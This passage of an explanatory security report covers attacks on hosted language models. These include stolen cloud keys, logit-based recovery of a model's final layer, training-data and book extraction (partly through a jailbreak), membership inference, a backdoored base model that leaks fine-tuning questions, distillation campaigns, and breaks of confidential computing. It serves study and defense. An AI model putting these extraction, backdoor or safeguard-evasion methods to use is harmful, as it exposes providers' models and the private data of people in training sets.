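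*Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes a separate series of thefts in October 2026, in which an intruder used credentials from an AWS account associated with Qubole, a data-processing company. Qubole's customers had created roles in their own accounts that trusted Qubole's. The intruder assumed those roles, read stored data in several customers' buckets and collected secrets, all without needing access to a language model.

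### Controls and their limits

In the Wiz case, a credential that expired after an hour could have passed the thief's first test, but it would have stopped working days before the bulk traffic began. Short-lived credentials don't provide this protection if the thief can request new ones. At Qubole's customers, assuming a role produces only temporary credentials, but anyone holding Qubole's own credentials could assume the role again. Google describes criminals who tricked people into pasting active session tokens into a fake portal, which got around passwords and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code).

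Microsoft advises customers to use Entra ID, its identity service, instead of API keys for serious work. But Microsoft says in its complaint that keys are the default for most Azure services. Customers who accept the default get the kind of credential that Storm-2139 allegedly stole, and Microsoft could reduce the problem by changing the default.

Permissions should limit which models a credential can run and in which regions. They should also limit who can switch on a model, because leaving models off is a weak defense by itself. Bedrock customers had to request access to a model before using it and, for some models, fill in a short form about their company, but Permiso saw attackers submit the form with false details. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that several of the 2026 victims had never used the model services the intruders activated. A company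 that does not use hosted models can forbid them for its whole AWS organization, above the level of any single account.

Restricting permission to run models works only if intruders cannot give themselves more permissions. Business Standard (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which the provider's service at first refused an intruder's requests to run models. The intruder then used a long-term key to obtain temporary credentials, gained more permissions and completed the steps needed for access. Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes.

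Google recommends spending caps and quotas for each model. A cap works only if the provider counts usage quickly and refuses further requests. An email warning of high spending does little against 200,000 requests in two minutes if the owner reads it the next morning. Like the spending limits on gateway keys, a hard cap can also interrupt the insurer's legitimate work. Without a cap, a thief can cause the same outage by using the whole quota, and the insurer also gets a much larger bill.

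AWS logs who called which model and when, which is enough to notice a new address or a sudden increase in calls. A separate log, which has to be switched on, records the text of prompts and answers. This second log can also deter some thieves, because a popular reverse-proxy program by default does not use a key whose account records prompts. Sysdig has seen other attackers switch the log off, so ordinary credentials should not have permission to change this setting. However, the log is a store of sensitive text that somebody has to protect, as described above.

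AWS introduced a new type of model request in 2024, and attackers began using it within 30 days. AWS logged these requests under a different name, so alarms written for the older type missed them.

### Who pays

The bill goes first to the account's owner. The Microsoft Customer Agreement, as the complaint quotes it, requires the customer to control who uses the service and holds the customer "responsible for any use of the Products that does not comply" with the agreement. This sentence supports charging the customer but does not mention thieves or stolen keys. A customer could argue that a criminal is not one of its users, especially if the customer was not at fault for the theft.

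In its lawsuit, Microsoft counts the value of the services that the defendants obtained toward the $5,000 threshold, as something they took from Microsoft. If customers paid for those services in full, the customers suffered that loss, and Microsoft's own loss was the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. Microsoft does not say in the complaint whether it charged the customers or canceled their bills.

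A provider may forgive the charges, but customers cannot count on it. If the key leaked from a breached platform, the customer may also have a claim against that platform, depending on their contract. After the break-in at OpenCode, some users reported bills of hundreds or thousands of dollars, amounts that hurt an individual but would rarely justify a lawsuit.

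## What queries alone reveal about a hosted model and its training data

A thief who can only query a model has much the same access as a paying customer, so most research on what a model's answers reveal comes from people with ordinary accounts. These researchers have tried to recover the model's weights and training text, and to reproduce its behavior.

### Solving for the last layer

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. By then the model has reduced the whole prompt to a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h. It gets the scores z by multiplying this vector by a matrix W, which has one row for each token:

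z = W h

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while d, the model's width, is usually a few thousand. All 100,000 scores therefore depend on a few thousand numbers. In the research paper *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this fact to recover W by querying the model.

A toy model with five tokens and d = 2 shows how:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, h = (1, 2) | Prompt B, h = (3, 1) | Prompt C, h = (−1, 3) |
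|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | −4 |

The attacker sees only the scores in the last three columns. Each score for prompt C is twice the score for A, minus the score for B. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of columns A and B, because every hidden vector with two entries is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The number of independent columns, called the rank, therefore stays at two however many prompts the attacker sends, which reveals that d is two. If d had been three, the third prompt would normally have given a column that no mixture of the first two could match.

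Columns A and B also contain most of the information in W. Side by side, they equal W multiplied by a two-by-two matrix made of the two hidden vectors. The attacker does not know that matrix and cannot find it with more queries, because doubling the first column of W and halving the first number in every hidden vector would leave all the scores the same. For a model of width d, the attacker learns W only up to an unknown d-by-d transformation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, W has about 410 million numbers and the unknown transformation has fewer than 17 million.

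On a real model, rounding errors hide the exact pattern, so the researchers looked for the point where additional columns added only rounding noise. They tested the method on six models with public weights, and for five of them the estimated width was within 1 of the true value. For the sixth, the smallest version of GPT-2, they got 757 instead of 768 because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

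### What the APIs gave away

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned every score. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the scores of tokens they chose, for example to keep a model from using certain words. An attacker could add a large bias to any four tokens to push them into the top five alongside the model's usual first choice. Subtracting the bias then showed how far each token's original score was from the first choice's score. Repeating this for other tokens filled in the rest of the column.

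OpenAI allowed the researchers to try this on five of its models and confirmed that the widths they found were correct:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

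OpenAI asked them not to publish the last two widths. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), they estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

The attack recovers exact weights cheaply, but only from one layer, which cannot run by itself. An intruder who wants the whole model still has to find the file that stores it. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to the previous layer, because the calculations there are not simple multiplications.

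OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 most commercial providers returned a log-probability only for the token the model had generated and no longer offered logit bias. However, *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models show the top 20 scores.

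Ellis and colleagues then attacked the narrower kind of API. Their method, NightVision, repeats unusual prompts until the same large set of tokens has appeared in answer to each one, then estimates the model's width from the rank of the resulting table. It also estimates the number of layers and the total size from how long the model takes to start answering. On 32 open models, the estimated width was wrong by 23% on average and exactly right for four. For models with more than three billion weights, the estimates of layers and total size were off by about 53%. In practice the attack needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of weights, or $200,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million, whereas the measurement was cheap and exact before the restrictions.

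Hiding the scores while keeping logit bias protects much less. An attacker can raise one token's bias until the model switches to that token, and the amount needed reveals the difference between two scores. Chen and Gong (2026) found in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding when the bias is added to a score can reveal the scores themselves, in at most 52 queries for a pair. In a separate experiment, they recovered a small model's entire W, up to the usual transformation, from its choice of tokens alone. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would keep some of its uses and stop their attack.

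### Training text that comes back out

Training makes a model more likely to continue a passage the way its training data did. If the effect is strong enough, the model has memorized the passage, meaning that some prompt makes it produce the text word for word.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, showed that queries alone could extract training data from a commercial product. ChatGPT, then running gpt-3.5-turbo, seemed to repeat almost none of its training data because OpenAI had trained it to behave as an assistant. The researchers found a type of prompt that made it stop responding as an assistant and produce ordinary internet text, which raised the rate of memorized output 150-fold. To check the results, they searched nine terabytes of public web text for identical passages at least 50 tokens long. They recovered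 more than 10,000 training examples for $200. The prompt did not work on the other commercial models they tried. They reported the problem to OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with longer texts. In August and September 2025, the researchers gave four commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue it exactly. They recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers used a jailbreak. Claude then produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 produced 4.0%, stopping at the end of the first chapter.

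These are the best results, and most experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. A famous novel is also an unusually easy target, because many copies and quotations of it are online and the attacker already knows how it begins. A letter that appears once in a huge training set is much harder to recover.

Data extracted through queries is also harder to verify. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) warns that a model asked for a customer's email address may invent one that looks real, so it counted a detail as leaked only if that detail appeared in the training data. An outsider usually can't make that check. Someone who extracts a password can try it, but an invented medical history may look as convincing as a true one.

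### Models fine-tuned on private data

Fine-tuning makes memorization more likely because the dataset is small and training often passes over it several times. Researchers often measure the effect with membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a text tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. For the insurer, a correct guess could reveal that a particular person had filed a claim.

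*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that compares a fine-tuned model with the public model it started from. The attack looks only at places where the fine-tuned model's top prediction for the next token is wrong, and measures how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the log-probability of the correct token there. The score is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases. If the log-probabilities at three such places changed by +0.9, +0.6 and −0.3, the score would be 1.5 / 0.3 = 5, which suggests that the text was in the training set. For an unseen text, the changes might be +0.4, −0.5 and −0.3, which gives a score of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

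Ilić and colleagues tested 10,000 texts from each training set and 10,000 others. They set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen texts. With GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, it identified 66.3% of the training texts, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method. With Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on news items, the figures were 46.7% and 15.8%.

A 1% false-positive rate produces many errors when the attacker tests many candidates. If the insurer trained on 10,000 letters and an attacker tested a million letters that included them, the attack would find 6,630 of the 10,000 at the GPT-2 rate but also flag 9,900 letters that were not in the training data. The attack is more useful against someone the attacker already suspects of having filed a claim.

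Training an adapter instead of changing all the weights reduced the leak. On one set of news articles, the detection rate fell from 82.6% to 1.5% for GPT-2 and from 99.0% to 17.6% for Llama-2-7B. But the 46.7% above also came from an adapter, so an adapter doesn't reliably protect a dataset.

The attack needs the probability of every token in a text that the attacker supplies. OpenAI once offered these probabilities but no longer does, and an API that returns only answers does not provide them. The method also works poorly on models that have not been fine-tuned. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on such models. In practical settings, that attack ranked a random training text above a random unseen one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for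 guessing.

Recovering private text that the attacker has never seen is more serious. According to the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), many studies of this assume that the attacker has the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model. Their success rates therefore do not apply to someone who can only send queries. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does not assume access to the fine-tuned model's weights, but it does assume that the publisher of the original model is malicious. Before release, the publisher trained the model to respond to a special instruction by repeating questions from its training data. The model still responded this way after another company fine-tuned it on its own data. Using only the fine-tuned model's answers, the researchers recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private training questions word for word.

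An outsider cannot rely on such a back door in an honestly made model. In one comparison, the researchers recovered 39.6% of the 5,000 questions from a model with the back door and 9.1%, or 455, from a model without it. They regard the second result as a failure, but a leak of 455 claims letters would be serious. Some of the 455 matches may be short, common questions that a model could produce without having memorized them.

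Both results depend on training the model to predict the users' questions as well as the answers, which is the default in several popular tools. Training only on the answers would remove the main cause of this leak, though the model could still memorize the answers.

A model is also more likely to reveal details that appear often in its training data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which invented secrets were planted in the training data and the models were then prompted to repeat them. With ordinary training, two of the models revealed most of the secrets that appeared ten times, while a third did so only at 50 repetitions. A policyholder's phone number in a single letter is therefore safer than a password that staff pasted into dozens of files. Passwords and keys are also the most useful finds for an intruder. *Practical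 Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding memorized API keys from a model's answers alone.

### Copying what a model can do

An attacker can copy a model's behavior through distillation, without access to its weights or training data. To copy the claims sorter, the attacker could send it 50,000 letters, record the category it assigned to each, and train another model on the pairs. The copy would make some different mistakes but might sort letters almost as well. A general model takes far more queries to imitate because it does so many things.

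Distillation is a standard technique, and AI companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese companies of doing it to Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described new campaigns and named seven companies:

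| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February account | Exchanges with Claude, September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
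| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; allegedly ran a resale service through a shell company |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count; allegedly bought recorded conversations |

The companies mostly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps it works through before answering, because another model learns more from a worked solution than from the answer alone. Claude normally shows only a summary of these steps. One company tried more than 12,000 differently worded requests for the full version, and a few succeeded.

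Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as coming from their own models. Those customers therefore sent their prompts, including working passwords, to Anthropic without knowing it.

Neither of Anthropic's accounts includes a reply from the companies. Anthropic says it identified them with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some of the February cases, evidence from other firms, but outsiders cannot check most of this. A joint US government advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) supports the general accusation. It accuses six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not named, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy.

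That last claim goes further than the published evidence. The number of exchanges shows how much the companies took but doesn't measure how much their models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, and only the accused companies could do that for their own models. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but its account gives no figures.

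The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and months after R1. Later versions of V3 might explain part of the discrepancy, though the advisory does not mention them.

Anthropic also has an interest here, since it competes with these companies and cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict chip exports to China. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusations within a long debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Using false identities and stolen cards is fraud under any view of distillation. A provider's rights over the answers it sells to a paying customer, beyond those in its contract, are less clear.

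### What a stolen key adds

An attacker with a stolen key can query a model at the victim's expense. Wiz recorded a thief using a stolen Bedrock key to make about 720,000 successful calls in 30 hours. That is more than four times the number of exchanges Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek in February, although nobody has shown that this thief was distilling a model.

A stolen key also makes calls appear to come from a legitimate company that the provider knows and that has a history of normal use. Anthropic says services that resell Claude to unauthorized companies often use stolen keys to get around its regional restrictions. If the provider blocks the stolen key's account, the victim loses access too.

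A key may also give access to a model that exists only in the victim's account. Outsiders can't query the insurer's claims sorter, so an ordinary subscription wouldn't let an attacker test whether a particular record was in its training set. If the key permits fine-tuning, the attacker may be able to extract memorized text that a model doesn't normally output. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that a fine-tuned GPT-4o reproduced long passages of books from plot summaries, while the unmodified model wrote its own version of the same events. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a similar finding for personal data that a model memorized before fine-tuning.

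Private endpoints sometimes return more detail than public ones. Many companies run models with vLLM, a free program that can return any number of token scores. An intruder who reaches such an endpoint could get the full scores needed for the simplest version of Carlini and colleagues' attack. However, the extraction studies described here are research demonstrations, and none reports a criminal using a stolen key to recover a company's fine-tuning data.

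### Limiting queries and outputs

Rate limits work best when an attack needs many queries from one account. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) proposes measuring a model's protection by the number of queries an attacker would need, on average, to extract any protected passage of a given length. If that number is about a million and each account is limited to 100 queries a minute, an attacker would need just over a week with one account, but less than two hours with a hundred.

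At its peak, the campaign attributed to Alibaba spread nearly 3 million exchanges a day across more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. A limit low enough to stop that would also stop many ordinary programmers. Anthropic therefore looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, and asks some users to prove their identity. The US agencies also suggest subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that those answers are less useful for training. This could work, but an honest customer flagged by mistake would receive worse answers without knowing why.

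Coarser outputs protect the weights fairly well, as the resources NightVision requires show, and the membership test of Ilić and colleagues fails when a model returns only text. Coarser outputs do little against the other attacks. Nasr and colleagues recovered training data from ChatGPT's text alone, Ahmed and colleagues did the same with books, and distillation requires only the model's answers. If the claims sorter returned only a category instead of a probability for each category, a thief could still copy it but would need more letters.

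### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Suppose the insurer could train on two datasets that differ by a single letter. Training is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(model in S, with the letter) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(model in S, without the letter) + δ

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. The usual method limits how far each example can push the weights during training, then adds random noise.

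The definition of differential privacy limits how well membership inference can work. If δ is small enough to ignore, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of unseen letters can correctly identify at most e<sup>ε</sup> × 1% of the training letters. With ε = 1 the limit is 2.7%, far below the 66.3% that Ilić and colleagues achieved against ordinary training. With ε = 5 the formula gives 148%, so it sets no limit. Customers therefore learn very little from a company's claim of differential privacy unless the company states its ε.

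The guarantee also weakens when a detail appears in several records, because it covers one record at a time. If a phone number appears in ten letters, the factor for all ten together is e<sup>10ε</sup>, or about 22,000 when ε = 1. A fine-tuned model is most likely to reproduce such repeated details. The insurer could count all the letters from one customer as a single record, but it would then need more noise for the same ε.

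Noise also makes the model perform worse. Zhang and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced the theft of training questions but often made the model substantially less useful. Differential privacy does not protect the weights or the model's behavior, since a thief can distill a privately trained model as easily as any other.

A membership test is not a reliable substitute for the guarantee. *Beyond Indistinguishability* points to models that repeat training text even though membership tests reveal little about them, so a company also has to test for extraction directly. Before training, it can remove duplicates and any details the model does not need. The claims sorter can learn to recognize a flood claim from records that omit the policyholder's phone number, and it cannot repeat a number that was never in its training data.

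## Confidential computing: encrypting models and data while in use

Providers can encrypt files in storage and traffic on the network, but the machine that runs a model has to decrypt the weights and the prompt to compute with them. An administrator, or an intruder with the same rights, can then copy them from memory without having to reconstruct anything from the model's answers.

Confidential computing is the main proposal for protecting models and data while they are in use. Special hardware keeps a program's memory out of reach of the host's operating system and administrators, and lets outsiders verify which program is running. Homomorphic encryption would avoid exposing data in memory at all, because it computes on data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes it as too immature to run AI models at the scale and speed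 they require.

### The protected region

The protected region is called a trusted execution environment. In the cloud it is usually a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, running on a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP technology. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host never receives. If every other tenant had a confidential virtual machine, an attacker who escaped from a container to the host, as SemiAnalysis's testers tried to do, would find only encrypted data there.

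Language models mostly run on GPUs, so confidential computing has to cover GPUs too. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) reconstructs how NVIDIA does this on its H100 GPU. The weights are unencrypted in GPU memory because the GPU has to compute with them, but a firewall blocks the host from accessing that memory. Data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU through a buffer that the host can read, so each side encrypts what it sends.

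Gu and colleagues found some leaks in this channel and reported them to NVIDIA. The contents of commands were encrypted, but the host could read and alter some of the information sent with them, and the timing of large transfers could reveal their size. A host could learn something about what the GPU is doing from these leaks, but not the weights or the prompts.

### Attestation

Attestation lets the customer check that a virtual machine is protected, since a dishonest host could start an ordinary one and lie about it. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a measurement of the software loaded into it. This measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if any part of the software changes. The hardware puts the measurement in a report and signs the report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The GPU produces a similar report about its own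 firmware and settings.

If the insurer ran its claims sorter this way, the process described in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* would go roughly as follows:

1. The insurer prepares a virtual machine image with the software that runs the model. It encrypts the weights, puts them in a bucket, and keeps the key in a key service outside the provider's control. A policy lists the image, hardware and settings to which the service may release the key.
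2. The provider starts the image on a suitable machine. The virtual machine can fetch the weights but cannot decrypt them yet.
3. A verifier, a program that the insurer trusts, sends the virtual machine a new random number. The processor and GPU reports must be tied to that number, so a recording of an old report will not work.
4. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the expected values. It rejects an unknown image, unexpected firmware or a GPU with its protection switched off.
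5. The key service sends the key to the virtual machine over an encrypted channel. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link.
6. The insurer's mail software sends a claims letter over a connection whose encryption ends inside the virtual machine. The model sorts the letter, and the answer returns the same way.

Someone who copies the bucket gets only encrypted weights. An intruder who starts a different program on the same host gets no key, because that program's measurement is wrong. If Fireworks had protected its datasets this way, the unauthorized job on its development machines could not have decrypted them.

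In this example, the insurer owns both the model and the letters, but the method also works for companies that do not trust each other. NVIDIA proposes it for AI companies that want to run a model in a customer's data center without letting the customer read the weights.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses Private Cloud Compute for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac to process. It introduced the system in 2024 on servers with its own chips. On June 8, 2026, Apple announced that some of this work would move to Google Cloud (MacRumors, 2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the hardware as NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA adds that the GPUs are from its Blackwell generation.

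Apple's devices trust only server software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Apple promises to publish all of that software for outsiders to inspect, to keep no user data after answering a request, and to give no administrator special access to a running server. These promises matter because attestation identifies the software but does not show whether it keeps prompts.

Apple also says it does not rely on confidential computing alone. For components that could leak user data, the proof of what software is running must rest on hardware from at least two independent companies, so a forged Intel report should not be enough. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, which makes it harder to add another one unnoticed. In June the company said it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview period, so the first users did not yet have all of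 them.

### The slowdown on language models

Encryption adds work whenever data or commands cross between protected parts of the system. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput (text processed per second) on NVIDIA's H100. The loss shrank with longer inputs and more simultaneous requests. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200.

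The most detailed recent figures come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran each workload with and without protection on the same machine, which had Intel processors with TDX and eight B200 GPUs:

| GPUs | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| 1 | Qwen2.5-72B, software adapted to confidential computing | Less than 1% in most tests |
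| 4 | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), long answers | 1.5% |
| 8 | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | 2.8–3.6% |
| 8 | MiniMax-M2.7, short answers | About 14% |
| 8 | Training models of about 40 billion weights | 10–13% |

The large slowdowns on one GPU come mostly from the software. Each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, a model needed about 185 commands for each step of generating an answer, which would add about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that otherwise took 4.51 milliseconds. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Standard software also makes the GPU wait while each new token travels back to the processor, which the adapted software avoids.

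When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds overhead that software cannot remove. The overhead is greatest while the model processes the prompt, so it is proportionally smaller when the answer is long. The claims sorter processes a whole letter and returns one category, so its relative overhead would be high on eight GPUs, but a model that simple should fit on one.

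Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing. Their headline figure of 1% to 3% applies to a carefully tuned system, and a company that turns on the protection without changing its software could lose a third of its capacity. They also did not measure how long startup and attestation take.

### TEE.fail: reading encrypted memory

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed the TEE.fail attack in October 2025. The attacker must control a server's operating system and have physical access to insert an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup built from secondhand equipment for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

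The interposer sees only encrypted data, but on these servers the same value stored at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. To sign a message, an Intel program looked up entries in a small table, and its secret signing key determined which ones. The researchers matched the encrypted text of each lookup to the encrypted table and worked out the key from a single signature.

Attestation relies on that key to show that the processor is genuine. With it, the researchers could sign reports that described an unprotected machine as a genuine, fully updated TDX machine. They also presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, and passed both checks while running a language model application with no protection. In the insurer's case, the key service would have sent the attacker the key for the weights.

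An attacker could extract a key from any suitable Intel server and then forge reports on another machine, without opening the server that the insurer uses, unless the insurer's verifier accepts only particular processors. The attack also works on AMD's SEV-SNP, where the researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their products promise to prevent. Both published advisories, according to SecurityWeek's *Cloud Security*, but Intel told the researchers that no update could change the memory encryption in existing processors. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a machine is in a secure data center, or releasing secrets only to processors on an approved list.

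*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains why new hardware is unlikely to solve the problem soon. An older Intel technology for personal computers resisted these attacks by changing the encryption with every write, but Intel has discontinued it, partly because it was slow. The server versions omit that protection so that they can encrypt far more memory.

### DDRop: discarding changes to memory

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described another interposer attack, using a device whose parts cost $159. An attacker can install the device in minutes and then work entirely through software on the host. A technician could install it, or someone could plant it while the server is being shipped.

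DDRop makes the memory silently discard selected writes. The processor then reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, and cannot detect that it is out of date. On TDX, trusted firmware clears a section of memory before using it for a table that controls which memory a virtual machine can reach. DDRop discards the writes that clear it, so data that the attacker left there becomes part of the table and gives the attacker's virtual machine access to all of the memory.

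The researchers used this access to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode. They copied its memory in readable form and then restored the original settings to hide the change. They also gave their own virtual machine, which contained a back door, the measurement of a trusted one so that it passed attestation. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that they demonstrated the memory theft only in TDX's default mode. The forged measurement also works in TDX's stronger, optional mode.

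A list of approved processors does not protect against tampering with an approved server. The customer still has to trust the provider's guards, technicians and suppliers, although confidential computing is supposed to make that trust unnecessary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that recommends confidential computing for models so dangerous that governments might try to steal them, but only if it includes protection against physical attacks, which TDX and SEV-SNP do not provide.

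### Attacks through software alone

Several attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP need no physical access, so they are closer to the remote takeovers described earlier. The attacker still needs deep control of the host, more than an ordinary tenant has.

In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that abuses the internal network connecting the parts of an AMD processor. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, a malicious host can read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. *Mior* (2026), published in September, describes a new attack through the same network. At startup, AMD's security processor sets up a table that records which memory belongs to which virtual machine. The attack diverts the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls,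 so its checks succeed but the real protections are never set up.

AMD has treated a related attack, described in *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), as a flaw in its product. The researchers reported the attack in September 2025, and AMD accepted the report and issued an advisory when they published their work in May 2026. AMD (2026) supplies the fixes as firmware, which server manufacturers distribute in their updates. The cloud provider has to install these updates, and SemiAnalysis found that many GPU clouds update slowly.

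Customers can normally use attestation to refuse a machine with old firmware. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the secret from which one generation of AMD's server chips derives its signing keys. Anyone with that secret could make a machine with old firmware look updated.

A genuine attestation report can also come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on how attestation is combined with encrypted connections. An attacker can relay a legitimate server's report, so the user's program approves that server but encrypts its data for the attacker's server. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems include the one Meta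 uses to process WhatsApp messages with AI.

These attacks are all research demonstrations, and none of the sources reports a theft that used them. They show that confidential computing makes reading a host's memory much harder but not impossible. An ordinary intruder who has taken over a host would probably need a known flaw in unpatched firmware, or a key that someone has already extracted from another server.

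### What the protection does not cover

Confidential computing would not have prevented most of the thefts in the earlier cases, because the thieves did not read memory from the host. A protected model still decrypts and answers requests made with a stolen key, and attackers can still distill it or extract its training data.

Attestation also shows only that the expected software is running, and that software may still have flaws. Hugging Face's dataset worker would have returned its environment variables to OpenAI's agents even if it had run inside a confidential virtual machine, because the worker could read them. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says its technology does not protect against vulnerable code inside the virtual machine or a compromised administrator of the key service. An intruder who can change the key-release policy can add a malicious program to the approved list and then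 receive the key without forging anything.

Data needs separate protection once it leaves the region. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* tells customers to keep every component that can read weights, prompts or answers inside the attested boundary. For the insurer, that would include a gateway like LiteLLM and any program that records letters for later testing. Cursor's traces and Notion's conversations were stored copies, so encrypting the memory of the machines answering live requests would not have protected them. It also would not protect an unencrypted backup of the claims sorter's weights.
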